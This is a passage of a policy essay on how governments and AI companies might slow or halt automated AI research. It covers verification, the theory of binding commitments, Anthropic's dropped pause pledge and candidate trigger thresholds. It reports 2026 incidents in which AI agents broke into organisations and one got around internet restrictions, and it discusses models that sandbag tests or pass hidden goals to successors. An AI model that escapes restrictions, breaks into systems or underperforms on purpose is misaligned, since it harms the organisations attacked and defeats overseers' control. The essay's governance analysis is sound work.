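- Researchers may not work on more capable general AI, or on anything that would make the agreement harder to verify.

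People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would monitor the chips, and governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. If a country broke the rules or refused to join, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then escalate.

The ban on research is the most unusual part. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to reach today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. Without limits on research, the coalition would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers.

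The halt would end when conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous. Signs of this might include a record of solving alignment problems over several years, a consensus that the methods work and a globally monitored project to continue development. These conditions might never arrive, and the team admits that governments lack the political will for such an agreement. According to Common Dreams, a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further by outlawing superintelligent AI permanently, though only in the United States.

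In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Thezvi objects that Amodei does not say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. Such a pause would answer the worry about authoritarian states, leaving the dispute over whether safe development is possible without a pause.

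### What slowing down would cost

The most direct drawback of a response is that AI's benefits would arrive later. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years afterwards. If he is right, many people would die in each year of delay whom AI could have saved. The loss would be smaller if human trials, rather than AI capabilities, limited the speed of medical progress. It would also depend on the type of response. Moving compute from research to products could bring some benefits forward, whereas a long halt would postpone everything that needs a more capable general model.

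A country that slows down alone may also lose its lead to less careful rivals. The Institute for Progress estimates that American models are about eight months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies halved their pace and Chinese companies kept theirs, the lead would last 16 months. If American companies stopped completely, it would last eight months, or around six by Scher and colleagues' estimate. But rivals might slow down too, because some train their models on the outputs of American ones.

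The Institute for Progress thinks tighter chip controls and measures against copying and theft might extend the lead to more than two years, which would leave much more time for a careful pace. Amodei also wants tighter controls. But they could make an agreement with China harder to reach. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's September plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

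Whoever enforces the limits gains power. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow research at every company except one it favours. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a related argument from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, that Amodei's plan gives officials a kill switch over AI without any check on the officials themselves. He also argues that large companies with many lawyers would end up writing the rules. Scher and colleagues accept that authorities could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, but think a private company in sole control of superintelligent AI would be worse. The danger varies between measures, because a waiting period with a fixed length gives officials less discretion than a power to approve each model.

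Restrictions can also make AI research harder to observe. After Amodei's September essay, Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Outsiders would then see slower progress while the gap between internal and public models grew, making it harder to notice a company gaining dangerous power. A limit on releases alone would therefore do little to limit automated research. Limits on research could also encourage secrecy, because a government that expects a ban on large projects has a reason to hide its own.

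### Enforcing limits at home and abroad

A government can enforce most of these measures within its own country without new technology. It can demand records, protect employees who report violations, and fine or prosecute a company that lies. The company cannot easily move thousands of staff and several data centres outside the courts' jurisdiction. The AI Futures Project, which has also designed an international plan, thinks it may be good to start with domestic rules.

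No court can compel the United States or China in the same way. Each would want evidence that the other was keeping its promise, because a country that cheated could gain a large advantage. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that when Anthropic raised the idea of a global slowdown in June, one of the conditions it named was a credible way to show that companies had slowed.

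The Institute for Progress describes several tools that might supply this evidence without exposing trade secrets:

- Meters in a data centre record power use and similar signals, from which inspectors infer what kind of work the chips are doing.
- Secure mechanisms inside the chips confirm limited facts about how their owner uses them.
- An automatic check repeats a small sample of the computing work to see whether it matches what the owner declared.
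- A trusted AI system examines confidential records, reports only whether the owner broke the agreement, and then has its memory wiped.

None of these is mature, and by some optimistic estimates barely 50 people worldwide work on them. They also cannot detect undeclared data centres, so intelligence agencies would have to search for those. The Institute for Progress thinks a reliable agreement today would probably require large-scale inspections or shutdowns of data centres. A mild agreement is therefore unavailable for now, even if both sides would prefer one to a halt.

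A limit on automated research is probably harder to verify than a limit on training. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, whereas AI agents that do research are already trained and may look from outside much like agents that serve customers. Scher and colleagues want the halt to come before anyone trains a system that can largely automate AI development. After that, they argue, governments would have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it, which requires more invasive checks.

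Political obstacles may outlast the technical ones. Alberto reports that in September President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Later that month the United States and China agreed to begin a dialogue on AI risks, which could at least consider what each side would accept as proof.

### How sure one has to be

Other things being equal, a response that costs more needs stronger evidence to justify it. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, H the harm it would cause, e the share of that harm that the response would prevent, and c the cost of responding. Responding is worthwhile if p × e × H is greater than c, that is, if p is greater than c/(e × H).

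Suppose the harm is 100 units. A waiting period that costs 1 unit and prevents a tenth of the harm is worthwhile if the danger is more than 10 per cent likely. A halt that costs 40 units and prevents four fifths of the harm is worthwhile only above 50 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the thresholds depend heavily on the size of the harm. If the harm is 1,000 units, they fall to 1 and 5 per cent. This is why Scher and colleagues think a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is enough to justify a halt, while someone who expects a serious but survivable disaster can accept the same probability and reject the halt.

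A response that is easy to reverse needs less evidence to justify it, because a false alarm does harm only until people notice the mistake. A regulator can shorten a waiting period within weeks, but after a long halt it could not restore a lost technological lead or bring back the people whom earlier treatments would have saved. A measure that imposes little burden is still a poor choice if it prevents almost none of the harm, and reporting alone would not stop an intelligence explosion.

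A single threshold for every response would therefore be either too high for the mild measures or too low for a halt. Companies could begin reporting now, because the evidence that AI already speeds up research at Anthropic is enough to justify such a small burden. A waiting period would require somewhat stronger evidence that the loop was accelerating, and a halt would require strong evidence of a catastrophic danger that the milder measures could not contain.

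## Why commit in advance instead of deciding later

Waiting to decide could do harm if companies behave worse because they expect leniency, if the people deciding give in to temptation, or if the decision takes too long. The benefit of committing early is still not obvious, because a government that waits for better evidence can do anything it might have promised earlier. Economists faced the same puzzle over fixed rules for monetary policy. Until 1977, according to *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, discretion seemed at least as good as any rule, because a central bank free to choose could always choose what the rule prescribed.

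### Influencing companies and rivals

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, showed how giving up a choice can strengthen a negotiator. In his example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 with the forfeit, so a seller who learns of the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The tactic fails if the seller can pay the third person a small sum to cancel the bet.

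The same reasoning applies to threats that nobody would want to carry out. Suppose a government threatens to shut down automated research at any company that lets AI systems train their successors unsupervised. If it carried out the threat, the government would lose tax revenue and perhaps its lead over a rival country. A company that expects the government to back down will ignore the threat. If a law makes the shutdown automatic, the company is more likely to keep people supervising the training, which would make a shutdown unnecessary.

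Schelling advised leaving as little discretion as possible over whether to carry out a threat, because when the time comes both sides will want an excuse not to go through with it. In 1950 the US agency running the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. The announcement was not credible, because the agency had not set baseline amounts and nobody could have told afterwards whether it had rewarded or punished a country. A promise to "take appropriate measures" if automation becomes dangerous has the same fault, since nobody could tell whether it had been kept.

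Schelling preferred a small penalty for each step to a drastic one at a critical point when behaviour builds up in steps. The automation of AI research builds up this way, so a threat to impose a waiting period that gets longer with each violation would be easier to believe than a threat to halt the industry.

His theory gives less support to a company's promise to stop even if its competitors don't. Competitors gain if the company keeps that promise, so they have no new reason to stop. To influence them, the company would have to promise to stop if they do and threaten to continue if they don't.

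### Plans that stop looking best

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave economists an argument for committing in advance that they had previously lacked. Suppose it is best for society that nobody builds houses on a certain flood plain. Once houses are there, the best policy is to protect them with expensive dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build the houses, and the government builds the dams. The government makes the best choice at each moment, but the result is worse than if it had ruled out protection, or the houses, from the start. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that such failures are surprising because they can occur even when all households are identical and nobody's goals conflict.

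In the two-period version, x₁ and x₂ stand for what people do in each period, π₂ is the government's policy in the second period, and S measures how well society does. A government that chooses π₂ only when the second period arrives leaves out this term:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁)

How much a government loses by deciding later depends on two factors. The first is how much people's present behaviour depends on the policy they expect later. The second is how much that behaviour matters to society, both directly and through what people do afterwards. If either is zero, the government loses nothing.

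In AI, the present behaviour that matters most is how much companies spend on safeguards. Suppose a company can build good safeguards for 10 units. Without them, its automated research will do 30 units of harm, which a halt would prevent at a cost of 40. A government that waits until the company reaches the threshold will not order a halt, because the halt costs more than the harm. The company expects this and doesn't build the safeguards, so society suffers the 30 units of harm. If a law made the halt automatic for a company without safeguards, and the halt would cost the company more than 10 units, the company would build them, and there would be no harm and no halt.

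Kydland and Prescott's other example is patents. Once an invention exists, society gains most by letting everyone copy it, but few people would invest in inventing if they expected this. By the same logic, a regulator may need to commit in advance to letting companies proceed once they have the required safeguards, because companies that expect new demands at every stage have less reason to meet the current ones.

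This argument applies only where people respond to what they expect. Kydland and Prescott contrast such cases with a "game against nature". Whether a model has hidden goals does not depend on what a regulator will do next year, so a government can gain by waiting for better information on such technical questions. The flood-plain example also assumes that the government knows what each policy would do. Nobody knows this for automated research, and a badly chosen rule would push companies towards the wrong safeguards.

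### Binding oneself against temptation

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore anything he says while he listens. *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes the philosopher Spinoza, who compared this with kings telling their judges to disobey any royal command that breaks established law.

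A company that automates its research can foresee a similar temptation. It would reach the threshold just when its models were improving fastest and it would lose the most revenue, and perhaps its lead, by pausing. Its executives would then have strong reasons to call the evidence inconclusive. To resist, the company needs someone who can refuse its orders, as the crew did. A court or regulator with its own powers would be much better for this than a safety officer whom the chief executive can dismiss.

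The comparison with Ulysses can also mislead. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, the political theorist Jon Elster (2000) says he once saw constitutions mainly as a way for a people to bind itself. The historian Jens Arup Seip objected that "in politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than his earlier view. He notes that Ulysses also put wax in his rowers' ears. When a leading AI company asks for a law to control the pace of frontier AI development, the law would bind its competitors too, and might preserve the company's lead. Legislators should work out who would gain from each provision, though the possible advantage to the company is no reason to reject the law.

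Krzysztof Pelc, a professor of international relations at Oxford, raises a further difficulty in his lecture *Ulysses Unbound* (2026). He asks his students how the shipmates know whether to trust the Ulysses who told them to tie him to the mast or the one who later begs to be released. A person who changes his mind may have given in to temptation or learned something. If new tests showed that monitoring worked well, a company that wanted to continue past the threshold could be right. A good commitment would therefore state what evidence would release the company from it and who would judge that evidence.

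### The time a decision takes

Suppose a government needs twelve months to respond: two to establish the facts, four to agree on a response, four to write rules and train staff, and two to make companies comply. If AI were advancing ten times as fast as it is today, those twelve months would bring as much progress as ten years at today's pace, and the government would have designed its response for systems that were long out of date.

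If officials had written the rules and trained the staff beforehand, the response would take eight months, equivalent to six years and eight months of progress at today's rate. If the government had also committed to a response, it would skip the four months of negotiation. The remaining four months would still be equivalent to three years and four months of such progress, so even an automatic response would need an early threshold.

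METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled. At that pace, a response that took twelve months to decide would be delayed by only two years of progress at the earlier rate. Lack of time is therefore a much weaker reason to commit in advance now than it would be during an intelligence explosion. But a government that waited for a tenfold speed-up before committing would have to negotiate the commitment while each year brought ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

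### When a fixed rule wins

A government that follows a fixed rule acts at once but may act wrongly. If it decides later, it can weigh more evidence and will make fewer mistakes, but its response may come too late to help much. Which approach is better depends on how often each leads to mistakes and how much harm the delay allows.

Suppose there are 100 similar occasions, and the danger is real on 20 of them. An unchecked danger does 100 units of harm. A response causes a loss of 10 units whether or not it was needed, and a prompt response prevents 80 units of harm. The fixed rule triggers a prompt response to 16 of the 20 dangers and produces 24 false alarms. Later judgement leads to a response to 18 of the 20 dangers and produces only 8 false alarms. The table gives the average loss per occasion, counting both the harm from the danger and the loss from responding. Never responding would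 result in an average loss of 20 units.

| Situation | Fixed rule | Later judgement | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short delay: a late response still prevents 70 units of harm | 11.2 | 10.0 | Judgement |
| Long delay: a late response prevents only 20 units | 11.2 | 19.0 | Rule |
| Short delay, but each response costs 40 units | 23.2 | 17.8 | Judgement |
| Long delay, but the rule misses 16 of the 20 dangers | 19.6 | 19.0 | Judgement, narrowly |

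These numbers are invented, but they show what the answer depends on. With the original error rates and harm per response, the rule does better than deciding later once delay reduces the harm prevented from 80 units to below about 63. If each response does 40 units of harm, false alarms alone account for 9.6 units per occasion and the rule does worse than never responding at all, so a rule with a poor trigger can be the wrong choice even when delay is very damaging.

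A government can also combine the two by letting the rule trigger the response and having a named body review the decision soon afterwards. If the review cut the loss from each false alarm from 10 units to 2 and never cancelled a justified response, the average loss would fall to 9.3 units, lower than for either method alone in any row. This works only for responses that are easy to reverse, such as a waiting period. The reviewers would also face the same pressure to give way that the rule was meant to guard against, so they should not depend on the company for their jobs.

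### Where if-then commitments come from

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 and explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Under such a commitment, a developer delays its work if the required safeguards are not ready.

His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The commitment would apply if a model could guide someone with a college education, no special expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend to a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer could then offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get this help, and store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that could not do this should not deploy or even store the model. In practice, it would probably have to pause development when tests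 showed that the capability was near.

Karnofsky hoped that people who disagreed about the risk could still agree to require safeguards if AI reached a given capability. Those who expect the capability soon will expect the commitment to bring safeguards soon. Sceptics who think the capability will never arrive can accept the commitment too, because it should require little beyond testing.

This compromise works well for weapons because almost everyone agrees that the condition would be terrible if it came true. With automated research, people often disagree about what it would mean as well as when it will happen. Noah Smith doubts that an intelligence explosion would be much more dangerous than today's progress, so he has little reason to accept a promise to slow down when one begins. People are more likely to agree on a condition about humans losing control of the research, which Dean Ball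 and Arvind Narayanan also consider dangerous.

The compromise may also weaken over time. A sceptic who signs because he doubts the condition will ever be met will want to renegotiate when it is about to be. An agreement that depends on such signatories therefore needs strong enforcement.

If-then commitments can help before anyone reaches the threshold, much as Kydland and Prescott's theory would predict. Karnofsky reports that Anthropic's teams had to hire many more people for a reasonable chance of having the next level of safeguards ready in time. The commitment also gave researchers a specific capability to test for.

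Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to keep companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He thought the framework would eventually need regulation, and probably international coordination. He warned that if extremely dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years, if-then commitments might not be ready to contain them. He also thought such commitments were a poor fit for risks that build up through many small incidents, where it may be better to notice problems and react. Automated research is partly a risk of this kind, since each task a company hands over makes little difference on its own.

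### Pledges that bind only if rivals join

Karnofsky suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause releasing a company if a competitor without similar safeguards was close to building more capable models. A conditional pledge, by contrast, binds nobody until enough others have joined.

In Schelling's example, two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second can cheat, so neither wants to pay first. If they divide the money into many small payments, each risks only one payment at a time and can stop as soon as the other does. Similarly, two AI companies could each move 5 per cent of their research compute to safety work for a month, check each other's records and then move more. This would require a reliable way to check, which does not yet exist between rival countries.

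*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a version for individuals. Researchers would promise to stop work on AI capabilities for an agreed number of months if at least a set number of employees at every frontier AI company signed the same promise. A website would verify each person's employer, publish running totals for the companies without naming them, and reveal the signatories only if the condition was met. The signatories could then take leave, walk out or work only on safety. The idea came partly from biologists who agreed to stop work towards "mirror life", synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

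Signatories would risk little at first, but they could lose their jobs if the pledge took effect. Those in the United States on certain visas would then have 60 days to find a new employer to sponsor them, and Chinese researchers could face consequences beyond losing their jobs. The author argues that even a pledge that never took effect would show how many people were willing to make a personal sacrifice, which an open letter does not show.

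Requiring every company to take part protects the signatories from being undercut, but it also lets any one company's staff block the pledge. If each of the seven companies listed in the proposal had an independent 80 per cent chance of reaching the required number of signatories, the chance of all seven doing so would be only about 21 per cent. Requiring fewer companies would make success more likely but leave more competitors free to continue. Automation also weakens this kind of pledge, because a strike slows a company less when AI systems do more of its research. The author accepts that the window for researchers to have a major effect may be closing.

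### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the best-known if-then commitment by an AI company. It defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

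Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. It instead contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for Anthropic's own safety work, and risk reports with provisions for external review. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

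One reason was competition. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". If a careful company stops and careless ones continue, the careful company loses influence and the danger may arrive almost as soon. Another reason, according to GovAI, was that the promise gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. A rule that punishes a company for reporting bad news can leave everyone less informed than having no rule. One remedy is to have outsiders decide whether a model has reached the threshold.

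Karnofsky, who had since joined Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset about the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast", but he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have got a different impression.

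According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that AI companies' safety commitments are worthless, and asked why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep. Readers of Karnofsky's post disagreed about his 2024 primer. One noted that it relied mainly on government policy and discussed escape clauses. Another replied that it would be odd to read a promise to delay as meaning "unless other groups are not also delaying".

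Anthropic had reserved the right to change its policy, so the wording gives the critics' charge little support. But the critics are largely right about what such promises are worth. In Schelling's terms, Anthropic was like a house buyer who can cancel the bet meant to bind him. Anthropic lists nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, four of them in the five months after version 3.0. Frequent revision is sensible while the science is young, but it means competitors and governments cannot rely on any particular clause.

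The policy still had some influence. GovAI writes that such frameworks became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic's reversal is therefore strong evidence against relying on a company's unilateral promise, but much weaker evidence against a law that binds all its domestic competitors. Such a law would not resolve the worry about foreign competitors.

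### The training pauses of 2026

Six months later, both companies stopped some of their work after incidents. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face a week earlier. Axios reported that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for its latest models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during faulty tests dating back to April. Its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, reported that the company had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

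On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around restrictions on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. By 25 September the company had also said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents in the summer in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

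These pauses are evidence in favour of deciding later. Two competing companies gave up valuable training time although no law required it. They could also fit each response to what had gone wrong, which a rule written in 2023 might not have anticipated. OpenAI acted faster the second time, within about five days and, according to the Press Trust of India, before any serious harm occurred.

However, the August pauses followed break-ins at other organisations, and in Anthropic's case, the first break-in happened months before the company disclosed them. OpenAI's August measures failed to prevent another escape in September. The companies decided for themselves when it was safe to resume. Since each had just suffered an embarrassing incident, the pauses are weak evidence of whether a company would stop because of a warning that the public had not seen.

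One step in August was a response to a capability. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that OpenAI could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached its "critical" level, and that it paused any internal work on the model that was not done under stricter controls. OpenAI's framework, as Karnofsky described it in 2024, already required a pause in development at that level. This looks like an if-then commitment working before the model had caused known harm, although the recent attack may have made OpenAI more cautious.

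Companies can therefore respond well by deciding at the time if a danger first causes visible incidents that are not too harmful, and if progress is slow enough to allow weeks of deliberation. Automated research may meet neither condition. A model that passed hidden goals to its successor might cause no incident until much later. If progress were ten times faster, the four weeks between OpenAI's discovery of the July attack and its announcement of a pause would contain more than nine months of progress at today's rate.

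## What should count as the trigger

The companies that paused training in 2026 did so after break-ins and escapes, which anyone could recognise as failures. Automated research might become dangerous without any such incident, so anyone who commits to a response has to name another event that will trigger the response.

### What a usable trigger needs

A usable trigger has to pass five tests:

1. It tracks the danger: it usually occurs when serious harm is becoming likely, and rarely at other times.
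2. People can measure it, and two competent teams with the same data would reach much the same answer.
3. It comes early enough for the response to take effect before the harm.
4. A company cannot easily avoid it by relabelling work or choosing convenient measurements.
5. A named person or body has to decide, by a known date, whether it has occurred.

It is hard for a trigger to pass all five tests. The clearest sign that research has become dangerously fast is that it has been fast for some time, and by then a response may be too late. A benchmark score is available early and is easy to measure, but it may have little to do with the danger. The table applies the tests to four kinds of trigger.

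| Kind of trigger | Tracks the danger? | Measurable? | Early enough? | Hard to game? | Who could judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research automated | Weakly | Partly, as it depends on how one counts tasks | Usually | No | Auditors with access to internal records |
| Ability shown on tests | Partly | Yes, until models score close to 100 per cent | Yes | Partly | Outside testers |
| Observed pace of progress | Closely for speed, poorly for oversight | Roughly | Often not | Partly | Analysts with data on unreleased models |
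| Loss of human oversight | Closely for oversight, poorly for speed | Poorly so far | Yes, if the rule covers what AI may start without approval | Partly | Auditors who watch the reviewers at work |

The share of research that AI does is easy to announce, but AI can do most of the coding and speed progress up only a little. The share also depends on how it is measured. Suppose AI does 1,000 coding tasks that would each take a person an hour, while people make ten decisions that take them 100 hours each. AI then does 99 per cent of the tasks, but only half of the work if each task is weighted by the hours a person would need. A company that wanted to stay below a threshold could report the lower figure.

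Tests of ability can give the earliest warning, because a company can run them before it lets a new model do any research. But a model may do well on tidy test problems and badly on open-ended research, and a misaligned model might underperform on purpose. Tests are therefore better for screening models than for measuring their ability. A model that fails at basic research tasks probably cannot greatly speed up research, but one that passes needs closer study.

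The pace of progress is the closest measure of the danger that comes from speed. A trigger based on it needs a baseline, since an ordinary year looks fast after an unusually slow one. Its designers also have to decide whether the cause of a speedup matters. Progress sped up in 2024 mainly because developers had found a better way to train models, and under a rule that ignored causes, this would have counted as automation.

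Some existing red lines concern human oversight, which a company can lose without any change in the pace of its research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes an international statement, the IDIAS Beijing Consensus: "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". An engineer who approves hundreds of changes a day without reading them would meet this standard. An auditor could test whether reviewers catch mistakes by planting known faults in the work that AI agents submit. If the reviewers caught 45 of 50 faults in January and 20 of 50 in June, the company would be losing control of its research even though a person still approved every change. The test would be inexpensive, but it would cover only the kinds of fault that the auditor had thought of.

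### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published thresholds for automated research. The table gives Anthropic's as of November 2026, OpenAI's from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company | Threshold | What the company says it will do |
|---|---|---|
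| Anthropic | AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one | Have strong protection against theft and close monitoring of its own AI development in place by then |
| OpenAI, "High" | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Meet its "High" security standard |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
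| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI use has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Strengthen security, and review the safety of wide internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Strengthen security further, and review the safety of wide internal use |

The companies set very different thresholds. Anthropic's is a doubling of the pace, OpenAI's critical level is a fivefold increase, and Google DeepMind does not put a number on "substantially". Only OpenAI's critical level leads to a halt. The others mostly require better security, which makes it harder for a rival to steal a model that can automate research but allows the company's own research to continue at full speed.

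Rodriguez writes in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that Anthropic would need security that could stop the world's best-resourced hackers. But the company no longer promises to pause if its safeguards are not ready.

OpenAI's critical level shows how late a trigger based on pace can be. Half of the definition requires models to improve five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. If "several months" means four, the company would make 20 months of progress at the 2024 rate before it met that condition. The other half, a superhuman research scientist, could be met sooner, but someone would have to show that a system was superhuman at choosing research as well as at carrying it out. OpenAI's announcement in September that it had built an "automated research intern" does not show whether it has reached its "High" level, because the announcement used a different definition.

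Under their policies, all three companies also judge for themselves whether they have crossed their thresholds, though outsiders can criticise the decision.

### Proposals from outside the companies

Davidson's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (March 2025), which he describes as a rough research note, sets out a more complete scheme. His danger threshold is AI that could triple the pace of a company's software progress compared with 2020 to 2023. If the compute needed to train a model of a given ability had been halving every year, it would now halve every four months, falling to an eighth after one year. Davidson compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in a year without extra computing power. He thinks tripling the pace would probably require AI that could automate more than 75 per cent of research tasks.

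A company that waited for a tripling would be in danger before it responded, so Davidson wants it to act on either of two warning signs:

- The company has made three years of software progress, at the 2020 to 2023 rate, in 18 months or less, and AI is a plausible cause.
- AI can do many research tasks on its own, enough that it might soon triple the pace. A company might choose ten tasks, for example, and treat success on five of them as the warning.

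The sign based on tasks is a backup in case progress jumps too suddenly for the other to work. A company that saw either sign should pause development unless it already had protective measures, including security that could keep out a well-resourced state and monitoring that could stop a misaligned AI from corrupting its successors. An outside body would also have to approve any decision to improve capabilities rapidly. Davidson also suggests limiting how fast the company may advance, but would lift the limit if the company were falling behind a clearly less careful competitor.

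The scheme passes more of the five tests than the companies' thresholds do. It combines two kinds of evidence, leaves a margin between the warning and the danger, and specifies what must happen next. Its baseline is now a weakness, because the speed-up of 2024 could take a company part of the way to doubling the 2020 to 2023 rate of progress with little help from AI. Davidson says the company should pause for a time anyway while it finds out why progress has accelerated. That is a reasonable precaution if it takes weeks, but a false alarm would be expensive if nobody could agree on the cause.

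The 20 participants in a two-day workshop, who came from universities, companies, civil society and government, put less weight on exact speed. In conclusions published in April 2025, they proposed safeguards that would apply once AI agents significantly automated or accelerated AI development. The developer would then have to understand the safety-critical details of how its systems are trained and tested, detect agents that misuse its compute, quickly tell its government about any catastrophic risk, and keep its software from being stolen. Most of these duties are worth having even if the threshold is too low, so the vagueness of "significantly" does less harm here than it would in a rule that stopped research.

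The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, began work on the same problem in August 2026 with an $875,000 grant, according to *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first essay in the institute's series, discusses how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards. A rule about configurations could treat the same model differently depending on what it is allowed to do. It might be routine for a model to suggest a change to an engineer, but not for it to make the change, start the training run and judge the result. A company knows in advance which permissions it gives its agents, so such a rule could take effect before any acceleration. The institute sees broad agreement that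 these systems need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus yet on what kind, according to its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* page.

### What AI researchers think of red lines

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people who do this research, for 40 to 60 minutes each, about red lines, which they define as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if crossed. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, three came from elsewhere in industry and two from nonprofits.

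Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea. Almost all favoured measures to increase transparency, such as mandatory reports on how much research AI does. Five clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often without being asked directly about it. Even those who supported red lines saw three difficulties with them.

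Red lines are hard to specify, verify and time. A forecaster at a nonprofit said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. A researcher at a frontier company called verification "a nightmare", and some participants thought enforcement would need unjustifiable surveillance. A red line could block useful work if it comes too early and is no use if it comes too late. One company researcher expected any threshold chosen now to look "pretty silly" in hindsight. A former company researcher saw an advantage in red lines, calling them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule may be worth having if nobody trusts the people who would otherwise decide.

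The participants did not agree on what they would look for, either. Coding ability, including the length of task an AI can finish alone, was the most common milestone, but it came up in only eight interviews. Three people mentioned gains in researchers' productivity, and one of them suggested a tenfold gain as the threshold. Another participant would have been more alarmed if people lost the ability to understand how a model works.

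The sample was not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom 25 took part, and ten of those came through personal connections and recommendations. The researchers used Claude to classify some of the participants' positions. The interviews are good evidence of the objections that informed people raise, but weak evidence of how common each view is. The interviews also took place before the acceleration at Anthropic, which might have changed some minds in either direction.

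### Did Anthropic cross its threshold?

Anthropic's threshold is the only one of these that has been tested publicly. In August 2026 the company reported that AI had sped up its progress by less than a factor of two. According to thezvi, the Claude Opus 5.5 system card in September put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. On 5 November, METR estimated it at about 1.9. Anthropic said in an amended prospectus for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

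Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, says Anthropic does not think the model has met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, a second amendment to the prospectus said the company had determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

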